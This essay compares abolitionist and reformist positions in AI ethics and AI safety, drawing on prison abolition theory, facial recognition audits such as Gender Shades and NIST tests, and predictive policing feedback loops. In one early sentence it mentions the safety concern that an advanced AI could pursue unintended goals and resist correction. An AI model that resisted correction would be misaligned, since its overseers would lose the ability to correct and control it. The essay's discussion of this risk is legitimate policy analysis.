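# Abolition and reform in AI ethics and AI safety: two internal splits and the alliances across them

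## What abolition and reform mean in AI ethics and AI safety

AI ethics and AI safety are two fields of research and advocacy about the dangers of artificial intelligence. AI ethics deals mainly with harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. AI safety deals mainly with loss of control over advanced AI and with its catastrophic misuse. Each field is divided between abolitionists and reformers. Abolitionists hold that nobody should build or use a particular technology, whether or not engineers could improve it. Reformers hold that people can keep building and using it if someone measures, corrects and supervises it.

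### The two fields and their splits

AI ethics grew fast in the second half of the 2010s, amid scandals over disinformation, biased algorithms and the sale of AI to armies and immigration police. In *Technology Ethics in Action*, a special issue of a computing journal that he edited, Green (2021) cites an analysis of 36 prominent statements of AI principles, of which two appeared in 2014 and sixteen in 2018. Two academic conferences on the subject met for the first time in February 2018, and one list of university courses in technology ethics had more than 300 entries. Companies published principles and set up ethics teams and advisory boards. Green thinks much of this was toothless. He describes "ethics-washing", in which a company uses the language of ethics to defuse criticism and resist regulation without changing its conduct. This is a form of co-optation, in which an institution uses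 critics' work or language to protect what they criticised. Abolitionists repeatedly bring this charge against reformers.

AI safety researchers worry instead that a system far more capable than people could pursue goals its makers did not intend and resist correction, or that someone could use a capable model to make a biological weapon. Most of these harms lie in the future, so the field relies on forecasts, theory and tests of what models can do. OpenAI was an early sign of the field's influence on industry. Elon Musk and Sam Altman created it in 2015, with more than $1 billion in donations, to reduce the "existential threat" from AI. In 2021, Green still listed OpenAI among the industry's efforts at ethical AI. That label fits less easily now because the ethics–safety boundary largely separates the two fields' people, funding, venues and priorities.

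Within AI ethics, the split is clearest over police use of facial recognition and predictive policing software, which directs police by forecasting where crime will occur or who will be involved. After audits found bias in such systems, reformers wanted vendors to fix it and outsiders to keep checking. Abolitionists answered that a facial recognition system that works equally well on everyone is still a surveillance tool, and that police will use it on the neighbourhoods they already watch most.

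Within AI safety, the split concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time. Reformers want training to continue under responsible scaling policies, in which a developer commits in writing to match each level of model capability with specified safeguards, and to stop if it cannot. Abolitionists want developers to stop now. They argue mainly that nobody knows how to control a system much smarter than its makers, and that if a safeguard fails once, there may be no second chance. Reformers reply that if careful developers stop, careless ones will take the lead.

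Few people on the "stop" side of AI safety would call themselves abolitionists. The word is associated with the movement against slavery, and its current political use comes from the campaign against prisons. Some writers in AI ethics adopted the word from that campaign, along with arguments about when reform helps and when it does harm.

### Where the distinction comes from

Those arguments draw heavily on André Gorz, an Austrian-French socialist whose book on strategy for the labour movement appeared in French in 1964. Gorz disagreed with social democrats who thought elections and parliamentary deals could end capitalism's harms, and with communists who refused partial gains because better conditions might make the system more bearable. He proposed the "non-reformist reform", a change based on what people need rather than on what the existing system can accommodate.

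Gorz never gave a precise test for a non-reformist reform, but *André Gorz and the Path Between Reform and Revolution* (Engler and Engler, 2021) identifies three recurring themes. The reform is a step in a larger plan. The way people win it matters as much as its content, so a raise of a dollar an hour won through a bitter strike differs from the same raise given by the employer as a gift. It also moves power towards ordinary people, as when workers gain control over production. Whether a reform qualifies can still depend on context. Gorz thought a plan for 500,000 new homes could be anticapitalist if the state expropriated the landowners and built the homes as a public service, but could support capitalism if it did not.

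Prison abolitionists gave the term "non-reformist reform" a narrower and more usable sense, a partial change that shrinks the institution it targets without making it more acceptable or durable. In 2007 the geographer Ruth Wilson Gilmore wrote of changes that "unravel rather than widen the net of social control". Akbar quotes this phrase alongside Gorz's own definition in *A Horizon Beyond Legalism*. In *What Non-Reformist Reforms Meant to Us*, Klare complains that Akbar, a fellow law professor, leaves out nearly fifty years of activism and theory between Gorz and Gilmore.

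The activist and scholar Angela Davis makes the historical case against relying on reform in *Are Prisons Obsolete?* (2003), where she points out that the prison was itself a reform. In the eighteenth century, John Howard in England and Benjamin Rush in Pennsylvania wanted confinement to replace whipping, branding and public execution because they believed isolation would lead offenders to change. In 1790, part of Pennsylvania's Walnut Street Jail became a penitentiary where convicts lived in total isolation. Charles Dickens visited a later Pennsylvania penitentiary in 1842 and judged the effect on the mind worse than torture of the body. Modern American "supermax" prisons also keep people alone for some twenty-three hours a day, and Davis says nobody now pretends that this heals them.

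Davis supports some reforms. She wants an end to sexual abuse and medical neglect in prisons, and sets the movement the task of making life inside more humane "without bolstering the permanence of the prison system". She objects to debating only reform, which helps to produce "the stultifying idea that nothing lies beyond the prison". She is equally wary of replacements that work like prisons, such as house arrest with electronic bracelets. But by her own account, penitentiaries replaced punishments as savage as burning alive, and a reformer can fairly ask whether people condemned in 1790 should have waited for something better.

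In an interview with Petitjean (2019), Gilmore answers the complaint that abolitionists only want to tear things down. She says abolition is about making things, and she treats organising as part of it. Her example is a fight over a new Californian prison that was due to open in 2000. Abolitionists campaigned for a prison moratorium, a halt meant to end when stated conditions are met. They recruited the state employees' union, whose members included prison secretaries, teachers and locksmiths, even though the union stood to lose jobs and had to oppose the powerful guards' union. By Gilmore's count, half a million Californians briefly called for the moratorium, and most participants in the wider organising were not necessarily abolitionists. The campaign delayed the prison but did not stop it. However, California, which she says had been opening a prison a year for 23 years, opened only one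 between 1999 and 2011. Gilmore, who was one of the organisers, attributes this slowdown to their work.

Critical Resistance, an organisation that grew out of a 1998 conference in Berkeley which Gilmore helped to organise, boiled the distinction down for campaigners. Critical Resistance (2022) puts four questions to any proposed change in policing:

1. Does it reduce funding to police?
2. Does it challenge the notion that police increase safety?
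3. Does it reduce the tools, tactics or technology that police have at their disposal?
4. Does it reduce the scale of policing?

Body cameras fail on every question. They cost money, give police another means of surveillance, and support the idea that policing keeps people safe when officers do it properly. More training does no better. The changes that Critical Resistance counts as abolitionist steps include capping overtime, withdrawing from militarisation programmes and shrinking the police force. Civilian review boards are harder to classify. Some campaigners want boards with the power to take tools and tactics away from police, which would satisfy the third question. Critical Resistance replies that no such board has ever existed despite more than fifty years of organising. Its objection is a prediction based on that record, and one successful board would weaken it.

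Much the same is true of AI. An algorithmic audit tests a deployed or marketed system for error, bias or breach of rules. Auditing police facial recognition does not in itself satisfy any of the four questions. Debiasing changes data or a model so that errors fall more equally on different groups, which may leave police with a better tool and a better argument for using it. A ban satisfies the third question, and so does an audit that ends with a city cancelling its contract. Whether an audit satisfies that question therefore depends on what people do with its findings.

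The questions fit AI safety less neatly. One can ask whether a rule cuts the money, computing power or scale of frontier AI development, and a responsible scaling policy need not cut any of them until a developer reaches a level it cannot make safe. The second question is harder to apply. Critical Resistance denies that police make people safer at all, whereas many supporters of a pause (a halt to training more capable AI, for a fixed time or until conditions are met) think advanced AI could do great good later. They object to building it before anyone can control it.

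### Blurred lines

Abolitionists themselves admit that the line between reformist and non-reformist reforms is hard to draw. Akbar imagines a campaign to cut a police budget of several billion dollars by five per cent. An abolitionist group backs the cut as a step towards having no police, while a reformist group hopes it will restore police to a proper, smaller role. Akbar holds that the demand counts as non-reformist only where people pursue it as part of a longer struggle for popular power. In a longer article, Akbar (2023) concedes that the framework often gives no clear-cut way to tell the two kinds of reform apart, but she values it for turning attention from expert fixes to the balance of power.

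*Reforming Abolition*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, argues that this distinction is too blurry to keep. It says that "non-reformist reform" replaces one elusive term with another and leads abolitionists to reject changes that would help people who are suffering now. The article also describes a strange pattern in which left-wing radicals attack progressive reformers but befriend right-wing libertarians who want to abolish the penal system entirely. It proposes looking at people's grounds for wanting abolition before looking at the end they seek. Youngjae Lee makes a related complaint about AI in criminal justice. Some scholars think abolitionists should welcome AI that could reduce the reach of the carceral state, while others think these tools lead to biased surveillance and imprisonment. Lee warns that abolitionists who call reformers agents of oppression will lose allies while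 governments are still settling policy.

Gorz had a partial answer to this. He expected socialists to work with moderates on particular reforms, and accepted the danger of co-optation because he saw no other way forward. But he insisted that the difference in goals stay at the centre of political debate, so that nobody could mistake a shared demand for a shared purpose. That condition seems right, and it applies just as much to alliances between abolitionists whose reasons differ.

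The four basic positions in AI ethics and AI safety look like this, with one typical demand for each.

| | Abolitionist | Reformer |
|---|---|---|
| AI ethics | Ban police use of facial recognition and predictive policing | Audit these systems, correct their bias and supervise their use |
| AI safety | Stop training more capable AI, and do not build superintelligence (AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) | Let frontier AI development continue under responsible scaling policies |

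Many people fit none of the four cells exactly. A moratorium falls between abolition and reform, and which one it is closer to depends on its conditions. It is close to strict regulation if developers could meet the conditions within a year, but works as a ban if nobody knows how to meet them. Responsible scaling policies also contain a conditional stop, but the developer makes the commitment and usually judges whether it has met the terms.

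One person can also take different positions on different technologies. In *Towards an Abolitionist AI*, Earl (2021) applies Gilmore's ideas to computing and names predictive policing and algorithmic sentencing as technologies for capturing and isolating Black people. He also recommends algorithmic audits and software that detects racist abuse online. Because he is an abolitionist about police software but closer to a reformer about much else, it is safer to apply the labels to a person's stance on a given technology than to the person.

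### How to measure an alliance

The question is whether abolitionists in one field now have more in common with abolitionists in the other than with reformers in their own. A joint letter is weak evidence of this, since one can always be found. A fair test would compare cooperation between abolitionists across the two fields with cooperation between abolitionists and reformers within each field, and with cooperation between reformers across the two fields. If reformers cooperate across fields as often and as closely as abolitionists do, then the growing political importance of AI would explain the alliances as well as abolitionism does.

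Counting contacts is not enough either, because some cost far more than others. Four grades of alliance, in rising order of cost, allow a comparison:

1. Signing the same text. This takes minutes, and signatories may have incompatible reasons, like the two groups behind Akbar's budget cut.
2. Holding a joint event, such as a march or a press conference. The partners have to appear together in public and answer for each other's company.
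3. Running a lasting joint organisation or bill. Here they must agree on wording, money and priorities, and keep agreeing for months.
4. Giving something up for the partner. One side drops a demand, loses a supporter or accepts a cost for the other's sake. The Californian union that opposed a prison where its own members might have worked comes close, although it had reasons of its own.

Two groups that share only an opponent can reach the third grade without either changing its views, so the fourth grade is the most informative. Demands and reasons need separate attention at every grade, because two groups may want the same ban for different reasons. The same scale applies to cooperation between reformists. A paper with authors from both fields counts as a shared text and a standing research institute as a joint organisation, just as a petition and a standing campaign do for abolitionists.

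## 2016–2019: audits find bias in facial recognition and predictive policing

Reformers in AI ethics based their case on tests. Between 2016 and 2019, a small number of researchers showed that commercial face software failed some groups far more often than others, and that predictive policing software could keep sending officers to the same neighbourhoods regardless of how much crime actually occurred there. Several companies improved their products, and politicians and campaigners cited the results. For a while, it seemed that measuring the harm would go most of the way toward ending it.

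### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) is the best-known of these audits. Joy Buolamwini was a computer scientist at the MIT Media Lab. Timnit Gebru worked at Microsoft Research, and one of the products they tested was Microsoft's. They tested software that labels a photographed face male or female. This is a simpler task than facial recognition in the strict sense, which matches a face to an identity, but vendors sold it as one feature of a larger face-analysis package.

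The usual test sets were unlikely to expose the problem because lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one US government benchmark and 86.2% of another common benchmark. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries whose parliaments ranked high for gender balance. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. Buolamwini and Gebru labelled the three lightest types "lighter" and the other three "darker".

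In April and May 2017 the two researchers ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a service of the Chinese company Megvii. The table gives the percentage of faces in each group that each product mislabelled.

| Error rate in 2017 (%) | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
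| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

A company could have cited the last column as evidence that its product was ready for sale. Darker women were about a fifth of the test set but accounted for 61% to 72% of the mistakes, depending on the product. Skin colour alone does not explain the pattern, because Face++ did as well on darker men as on lighter men.

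The European portraits tended to be sharper than those from Rwanda and Senegal, which could have explained the gaps. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore analyzed the South African portraits separately, since these were of good quality and included people of both skin groups. The same gaps appeared, and all of Microsoft's errors on these portraits involved darker-skinned women. The researchers could not say exactly what caused the gaps, because none of the companies disclosed its training data.

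The portraits were posed and well lit, so the software probably performed better on them than it would on ordinary snapshots. But *Gender Shades* tested gender classification, and left open whether the gaps carried over to identification, where a mistake can match a woman to a stranger's mugshot. Buolamwini and Gebru defined accountability as reporting results by subgroup and "actively working to close performance gaps". They said it should also include consent and redress, but did not pursue either.

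### What the companies did next

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the Gender Shades test on 21 August 2018 to see whether the vendors had improved their systems. The auditors had sent the original paper to IBM, Microsoft and Face++ in December 2017 with the names removed, giving them time to respond, and had named them publicly in February 2018. They borrowed this procedure from computer security, where researchers warn a vendor about a flaw before publishing it. IBM released a new version 66 days after the warning, while Microsoft and Face++ took a little over six months.

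All three companies improved most on darker-skinned women, the group for which their error rates had been highest, cutting those rates by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups shrank from 20.8 points to 1.5 at Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++, and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. Overall error also fell, by 5.7 to 8.3 points, so in this case the companies did not have to trade accuracy for fairness.

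Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first audit had left out. Amazon mislabelled 31.4% of darker women and Kairos mislabelled 22.5%. Neither made any errors on lighter men. Amazon's error rates in 2018 were similar to those of IBM and Face++ in 2017, which suggests that public naming had pushed the companies in the first audit to act.

The evidence that the audit led the companies to improve is only suggestive. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so nobody knows how much they had improved on their own, and the three named companies might have released better versions anyway. They could also have tuned their software to this type of portrait. The auditors kept the image set private, but their paper described it well enough for IBM to build a replica. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% on darker women, where Raji and Buolamwini found 16.97%. Most of the difference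 seems to come from IBM counting only answers that its software gave with at least 99% confidence. A company that tests its own software can choose such rules, which is a good argument for outside auditors.

Closing the error gap meant collecting more faces, which many critics of surveillance wanted to prevent. To get more varied faces, IBM assembled a data set called Diversity in Faces from photographs that people had uploaded to the website Flickr under open licences. Those people had no way of knowing that their pictures would help to develop facial recognition.

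All these scores are now history. They describe software from 2017 and 2018, and IBM left the facial recognition market in 2020.

### What US government tests find now

The best current evidence comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency that tests face recognition algorithms submitted by developers. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) shifted the question from whether software labels a person's sex correctly to whether it identifies the person correctly. It covered 189 algorithms from 99 developers, according to Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of bias in facial biometrics*. It measured false negatives, where software fails to link two photographs of one person, and false positives, where it links photographs of two different people. When comparing two photographs, many algorithms gave false positives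 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, though the size of the gap depended heavily on the algorithm. In searches of a database of 1.6 million FBI mugshots, some algorithms showed no such gap, and NIST noted that the most equitable were also among the most accurate.

A tiny error rate can still produce many false matches in a search, because the software compares one face with everyone in the database. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) gives a hypothetical example of a database with 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The software wrongly matches two different women once in 100,000 comparisons, and two different men once in 10 million. A search for a woman who is not in the database has a roughly 20% chance of a false match (20,000 ÷ 100,000). For a man, the chance is roughly 0.8% (80,000 ÷ 10,000,000). In 1,000 such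 searches for each sex, the software would produce about 200 false matches for women and 8 for men, even though women are only a fifth of the database.

According to NIST's guide, last updated on 22 December 2025, the leading algorithms are very accurate, but their errors are generally still spread unevenly across demographic groups. The gaps are much larger for false positives than for false negatives. False positives are more common for Asian and African faces, for women, and for the old and the very young, with exceptions. The gaps also vary widely between algorithms. One of the guide's example algorithms wrongly matched East Asian women about 200 times as often as East European women, and only a small part of that difference arose because the database held more than three times as many East Asian women. Another algorithm kept its rate within three times the rate for East European women.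 Some developers have narrowed their gaps since 2019.

Better cameras would help only with false negatives, which often come from poor pictures, such as those that underexpose dark skin. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that false positives differ between groups even when the photographs are excellent. One cause is training data with too few faces from a group, which can lead the software to give photos of different people from that group similarity scores that are too high.

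In a June 2026 talk on whether face recognition is a solved problem, Patrick Grother, who leads much of this testing, said that a search with a leading algorithm will succeed if the person is in the database and the photograph is recent enough and of reasonable quality (Grother 2026, *Face Recognition*). He still listed demographic differences among the caveats. For one algorithm, he showed that two Polish men aged 20 to 35 falsely matched about once in 24,000 comparisons, while two Ghanaian men in the same age range did so about once in 1,550, roughly fifteen times as often.

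Buyers can limit false positives by adjusting the threshold, the similarity score above which a system declares a match. NIST advises setting it so that false positives stay low for the worst-affected group, though this means more missed matches for everyone. The advice does not help with the systems police investigators have traditionally used, which have no threshold and return a fixed number of the most similar faces, however dissimilar these may be. If the suspect is not in the database, every face on the list belongs to someone else, and only careful human review can rule them out.

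Police do not always check face matches carefully. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026) counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States, as of March 2026, that involved a mistaken match. Police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking, although surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant. A lower error rate makes mistaken matches less likely, but it does not ensure that officers check them against other evidence.

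### Predictive policing in Oakland

Police records are a poor guide to where crime happens because they also reflect where officers have been looking. In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a non-profit organisation, and William Isaac showed how this could affect a forecast. They worked with the published algorithm behind PredPol, a program that Los Angeles and other cities used. After each crime, the algorithm raises the forecast nearby for a while, rather as an earthquake raises the risk of aftershocks.

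Kristian Lum and William Isaac gave PredPol's algorithm police records of drug crime in Oakland, California, for 2010 and had it forecast 2011. For comparison, they used census data and a national survey to estimate where people in the city actually used drugs. According to Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland* (2016), police had recorded about 200 times as many drug arrests in West Oakland and around International Boulevard as elsewhere. The algorithm targeted these neighbourhoods, which were already heavily policed. Isaac told Mic, for *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, that such software mostly served "to validate police decisions".

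Some readers objected that PredPol learns from crime reports, not arrests. Lum answered in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the Oakland data were the police department's crime reports, and that the article had simplified the wording for a general audience. This only partly meets the objection, because drug offences are a hard case for the software. Few people call the police to report a drug sale they took part in, so nearly all the records come from officers' own activity. Burglary victims do call, so forecasts of burglaries should be less affected. The study was also a simulation, so it shows what the program would have recommended in Oakland but does not directly show how it affected policing in the cities that bought it.

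Other programs made predictions about people instead of places. Lum and Isaac open their paper with Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old Black man whom Chicago's police algorithm had listed as at risk of involvement in violence, although he had no violent criminal record. He learned of the list when an officer came to his door and warned him to commit no further crimes.

### Two districts with equal crime

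*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explained the Oakland result with a simple model of a police department that has one officer and two districts. Each morning the software picks a district at random, with probability proportional to the number of past incidents on record there. If the officer finds a crime, the software adds it to the record.

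Suppose that crime is equal, and the officer finds an incident on half of all visits to either district. District A happens to start with 20 recorded incidents and district B with 10, perhaps because police used to patrol A more. A good forecast would learn to send the officer to each district half the time. Instead, this happens:

1. A has 20 of the 30 records, so the officer goes there on two days out of three.
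2. The chance that a given day adds a record in A is 2/3 × 1/2, or 1/3. For B it is 1/3 × 1/2, or 1/6.
3. A therefore gains records twice as fast as B, purely because the officer is there twice as often.
4. After 900 days the officer has found about 450 incidents, 300 of them in A and 150 in B. The totals are now 320 and 160, and A still has two-thirds.

The department began with 30 records and now has 480, which together seem to confirm that A has twice as much crime. Individual runs vary around this average. Ensign and colleagues show that A's long-run share is a random draw from a beta distribution, a standard probability curve over the numbers from 0 to 1, whose shape depends only on the two starting counts. With counts of 20 and 10, A ends up with the larger share in about 97 of 100 runs. The formula does not include the crime rate, so collecting more data of the same sort cannot correct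 the error.

The problem is worse if crime rates differ slightly. If an officer finds crime on 10% of visits to one district and 11% of visits to the other, the software eventually sends every patrol to the second, though a proportional split would give it about 52%. The records grow like money in two savings accounts. If both accounts pay the same interest, their balances keep the same ratio, but if one pays 11% and the other 10%, the first eventually holds almost all the money, whatever the opening balances. Reports from residents reduce the effect, since they arrive whether or not an officer is present, but do not remove it.

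Ensign and colleagues propose a simple correction: discard some of the incidents officers find, and a larger share in the places they visit most. In the example, the officer spends two-thirds of the time in A, so the software drops two-thirds of the incidents found there and one-third of those found in B. The daily chance of a new record is then 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/9 in A and 1/3 × 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/9 in B. The software recalculates these fractions as the totals change. After 900 days, each district has gained about 110 records, and A's share has fallen to around 52% and is still moving toward half. Survey statisticians use a similar method when some people were more likely than others to be sampled.

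"Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing" (2018) tests its correction on drug-incident data from Oakland. The area with the most recorded incidents had 609 and a randomly chosen area had 7, a ratio of 87 to 1, but estimated drug use was only about 1.6 times as high in the first. Based on those estimates, the first area should have received 61% of the patrols divided between the two. The uncorrected model sent every patrol there, while the corrected model settled near 61%. The researchers also simulated PredPol itself in 300 year-long runs, and its allocations varied widely from run to run. When they applied the correction by filtering the incidents fed into PredPol, the allocations stayed around the correct ratio, though still with plenty of noise. The filter doesn't require access to the program's code, so it can be used when a vendor keeps the code secret.

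This is a clear example of reform, in which someone identifies a flaw, proves why it occurs and supplies a fix. But the proof assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go, and the paper says the fix may fail without that assumption. Critics of the police would dispute that assumption first. If officers in A stop and search people for conduct they would overlook in B, they will find more crime per visit in A, and the correction will preserve that difference as though it were real. The fix also assumes that patrols should follow crime, which police abolitionists deny.

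In the *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019), Gebru describes the same loop in hiring tools, which learn from past hires, favour similar applicants, and then learn from those choices as well.

### The reform programme

These findings led to a set of demands. The most modest was that vendors publish error rates for each group, which NIST now does for the algorithms it receives. Some reformers wanted regulators to step in. In 2018, Amazon's face software wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to mugshots in a test. Route Fifty's *Facial recognition* (2018) reported that Buolamwini then said facial recognition was not ready for general use and called on the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, to do more. Amazon responded to the test by arguing that banning a new technology because some people might abuse it would leave everyone worse off.

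Microsoft set up an internal ethics committee in 2018, and IBM published principles. In June 2020, amid mass protests against racism in the United States, IBM stopped selling facial recognition, Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until a federal law regulated the technology. These pledges went much further than the companies' response to *Gender Shades*, which was to improve their products and keep selling them. The audits had been public for more than two years by then, so the protests probably did more than the audits to bring about the pledges. Companies can easily withdraw such pledges, which do not bind competitors.

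*Facial Recognition Technologies in the Wild* (Learned-Miller, Ordóñez and colleagues, 2020) proposed a more durable measure, a federal office modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, which sorts medical devices by risk and requires makers of the riskiest to prove their safety before sale. Buolamwini was one of the four authors, and the work drew on a foundation grant to the Algorithmic Justice League, which she founded. The office would in effect license face software, sorting uses by risk and setting matching controls, so that unlocking a phone would not face the same rules as searching a crowd. According to the League's summary, the plan includes "redlines" as well as guidelines.

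The plan for a federal regulator left room for prohibition and addressed more than accuracy. Erik Learned-Miller, the lead author, listed privacy, surveillance and profiling alongside unequal performance among the technology's problems, according to BusinessWest's *Researchers Call for New Federal Authority to Regulate Facial-recognition Technology*. It was still a reformer's plan, because an expert agency would decide case by case and most uses could go ahead once they met the conditions. It also needed Congress to act, whereas a city council could ban police use of the technology by itself.

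### The case for audits

Refusing to build a technology does not change the version somebody else is selling. If Buolamwini and Gebru had only refused to work on face software and urged others to refuse, the three companies would have had no measured error rates to respond to. Their tests led to better products within seven months. This is the reformers' best argument, and it matters to anyone who has to live with these systems in the meantime.

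Others also used the evidence for their own purposes. Kamala Harris, then a senator, cited *Gender Shades* in letters to federal agencies, and shareholders cited it when they asked Amazon to stop selling face recognition to police. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its stores for five years, partly because false match rates were higher in stores that served mainly Black and Asian communities. The agency could hardly have shown this without counting errors. The AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry, calls audits "pivotal in galvanizing advocacy" about the harms of AI.

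A weakness in the argument for audits is that vendors fix what auditors measure. The 2018 improvements were in labelling people's sex, and a year later NIST still found large demographic gaps in face matching, the task police care about. Auditors also need access to the software. *Gender Shades* was possible because anyone could buy the products, but researchers who test software in ways a vendor has not advertised risk breaking its terms of service or even US computer-fraud law. Audits of error rates also don't measure the harms that accurate software would cause, and abolitionists start from those harms.

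Abolitionists also relied on the audits. In 2021 a coalition of civil society groups asked for a federal moratorium on facial recognition, and Access Now's *Coalition letter requesting federal moratorium on the use of facial recognition technology* (2021) cites *Gender Shades*, NIST's tests and press reports of wrongful arrests. Reformers had produced much of the evidence for a halt that many of them had not asked for. This is a weaker sign of alliance within AI ethics than a shared signature, because the coalition could cite the audits without the auditors' consent. But the two camps were working from the same facts and disagreed about what to do with them.

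## 2017–2026: the case for abolishing police AI, and what bans achieved

Six months before *Gender Shades* came out, Hassein (2017) argued in *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition* that Black people had little reason to want face software to recognise them better. Nabil Hassein, a software developer who wants to abolish police and prisons, sympathised with Joy Buolamwini, who had put on a white mask so that a face program would detect her. But he doubted that reliable identification would help people like her. Researchers at Georgetown University had found that half of American adults were in a police face database, and Baltimore police had used the technology on people who joined the uprising after Freddie Gray's death. Hassein suggested demanding a ban on police use. In the meantime, he thought, Black people might gain "some temporary advantages" from software that could not see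 them properly.

That advantage is smaller than it looks. A camera that fails to detect someone's face hides them, but the larger racial gaps that NIST found are in false positives, and someone whom police mistake for a suspect is worse off than someone they identify correctly. Hassein's main point still holds, because he objects to correct matches too.

### Why abolitionists do not want better software

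In *Facial Recognition is the Plutonium of AI* (2019), Luke Stark argued that no improvement could make the technology acceptable. He was then a researcher at Microsoft, whose president was calling for regulation of face software, not a ban. Stark pointed out that the software turns a face into numbers, then compares and ranks them against others. Administrators and scientists have for centuries used such measurements to sort people into races and to put some races below others. He concluded that even a system able to map every face perfectly would remain "irredeemably discriminatory".

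He then argues that each claimed benefit is either too dangerous or easy to get in some other way. He compares using face recognition to confirm someone's identity online, when other methods work as well, to heating a house with plutonium. He would ban it "for almost all practical purposes". The exceptions might include devices that help visually impaired people, which he suggests the Food and Drug Administration could regulate. Learned-Miller and colleagues, who wanted to license face software, chose the same agency as their model, so the two proposals differ mainly in how many uses they would allow.

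The step from numbers to racism is the weakest part of Stark's case. A phone that checks whether its owner is holding it compares a face with stored pictures of the same face and puts nobody in a racial category. Fingerprint readers also turn bodies into numbers, but few people think that makes them racist. Stark also draws on a simpler argument from Woodrow Hartzog and Evan Selinger, who called for a total ban in 2018. They pointed out that people cannot easily hide or change their faces, that governments already hold millions of named photographs such as those on driving licences, and that cameras are cheap and already widespread. This argument does not depend on a theory of race, and it becomes more worrying as the software improves, so reformers cannot answer it by promising accuracy.

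The sociologist Ruha Benjamin gave the abolitionists much of their vocabulary. Kendra Calhoun's AAIHS review of Benjamin's 2019 book *Race After Technology* describes the "New Jim Code" as technology that reproduces existing inequality but that people consider more objective than earlier discrimination. Benjamin objects to calling a racist result a "glitch" in an otherwise sound system, because engineers can then fix the glitch and leave the system in place. In *Technology, Optimism, and Race Featuring Ruha Benjamin*, an episode of the podcast The Received Wisdom, she said that training software to tell Black faces apart might look like progress, but that the software can do more harm as it improves.

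Her clearest example, from Science Friday's *Protests Shine Light On Facial Recognition Tech Problems* (2020), is Pattern, a risk score that US officials used to help decide which prisoners to release during the pandemic. It rated 30% of white men and 7% of Black men as minimum risk. A reformer would say that a corrected score would have let more Black men out of overcrowded prisons when release could save their lives. Benjamin worries about accountability, because people can challenge a biased judge by name, but officials can defend a biased score by saying that a machine has no prejudices. She doesn't oppose all use of data, and praises the Anti-Eviction Mapping Project, which uses it to list the landlords who evict the most tenants.

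In 2018 the legal scholar Julia Powles described the effort to "solve" bias as a diversion from the question of whether anyone should build these systems. The disagreement had reached the general press by the end of 2019, when Axios' *A tug-of-war over biased AI* divided AI's critics into "bias-fixers", who included most of the big technology companies, and "bias-blockers", who thought AI had no place in some high-stakes decisions.

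Efforts to fix bias could also harm the people they were supposed to help. The AI Now Institute describes how Black homeless people in Los Angeles and Atlanta gave face scans for five-dollar Starbucks gift cards, and asks whether researchers should collect more data from people who already live under heavy surveillance.

### Equal error rates and unequal scanning

Abolitionists claim that equal accuracy would still leave some groups with most of the harm. A little arithmetic can test this.

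Suppose police scan 50,000 faces and compare each one with a watch list. The software wrongly flags 0.1% of the people in every group who are not on the list, so an audit of error rates would find no bias. Police receive 50 false alerts (50,000 × 0.001). If 70% of those scanned belong to one group because of where police put the cameras, 35 of the 50 false alerts are for people in that group.

Suppose this happens in a city of 500,000, where the group has 150,000 members. Its members are falsely flagged about 23 times per 100,000 people (35 ÷ 150,000), compared with about 4 times per 100,000 for everyone else (15 ÷ 350,000). Members of the group are more than five times as likely to be falsely flagged, even though the software treats every scanned face the same.

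The table varies the example. The group is "group A", and police scan 50,000 faces each time.

| | Error rate, group A | Error rate, others | False alerts, group A | False alerts, others | Group A's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software is worse on group A | 0.1% | 0.01% | 35 | 1.5 | 96% |
| Equal but poor | 0.1% | 0.1% | 35 | 15 | 70% |
| Equal and good | 0.01% | 0.01% | 3.5 | 1.5 | 70% |
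| Equal and good, and police move cameras so that group A is 30% of those scanned | 0.01% | 0.01% | 1.5 | 3.5 | 30% |

Equal error rates alone can be worthless. Between the first two rows the gap disappears only because the software gets worse for everyone else, and group A still gets 35 false alerts. A real improvement, as in the third row, prevents nine-tenths of those alerts. Reformers can fairly call that a large gain, since each false alert may mean a frightening stop or an arrest. But group A's share stays at 70% until police move the cameras, which is a policing decision that engineers can't make.

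The table also leaves out abolitionists' main objection, which is to the scanning itself. In the first three rows, police scan 35,000 people from group A, most of whom have done nothing wrong, and better software does not reduce that number. Reformers could limit it with rules on where and when police may scan, but such rules go well beyond auditing or debiasing.

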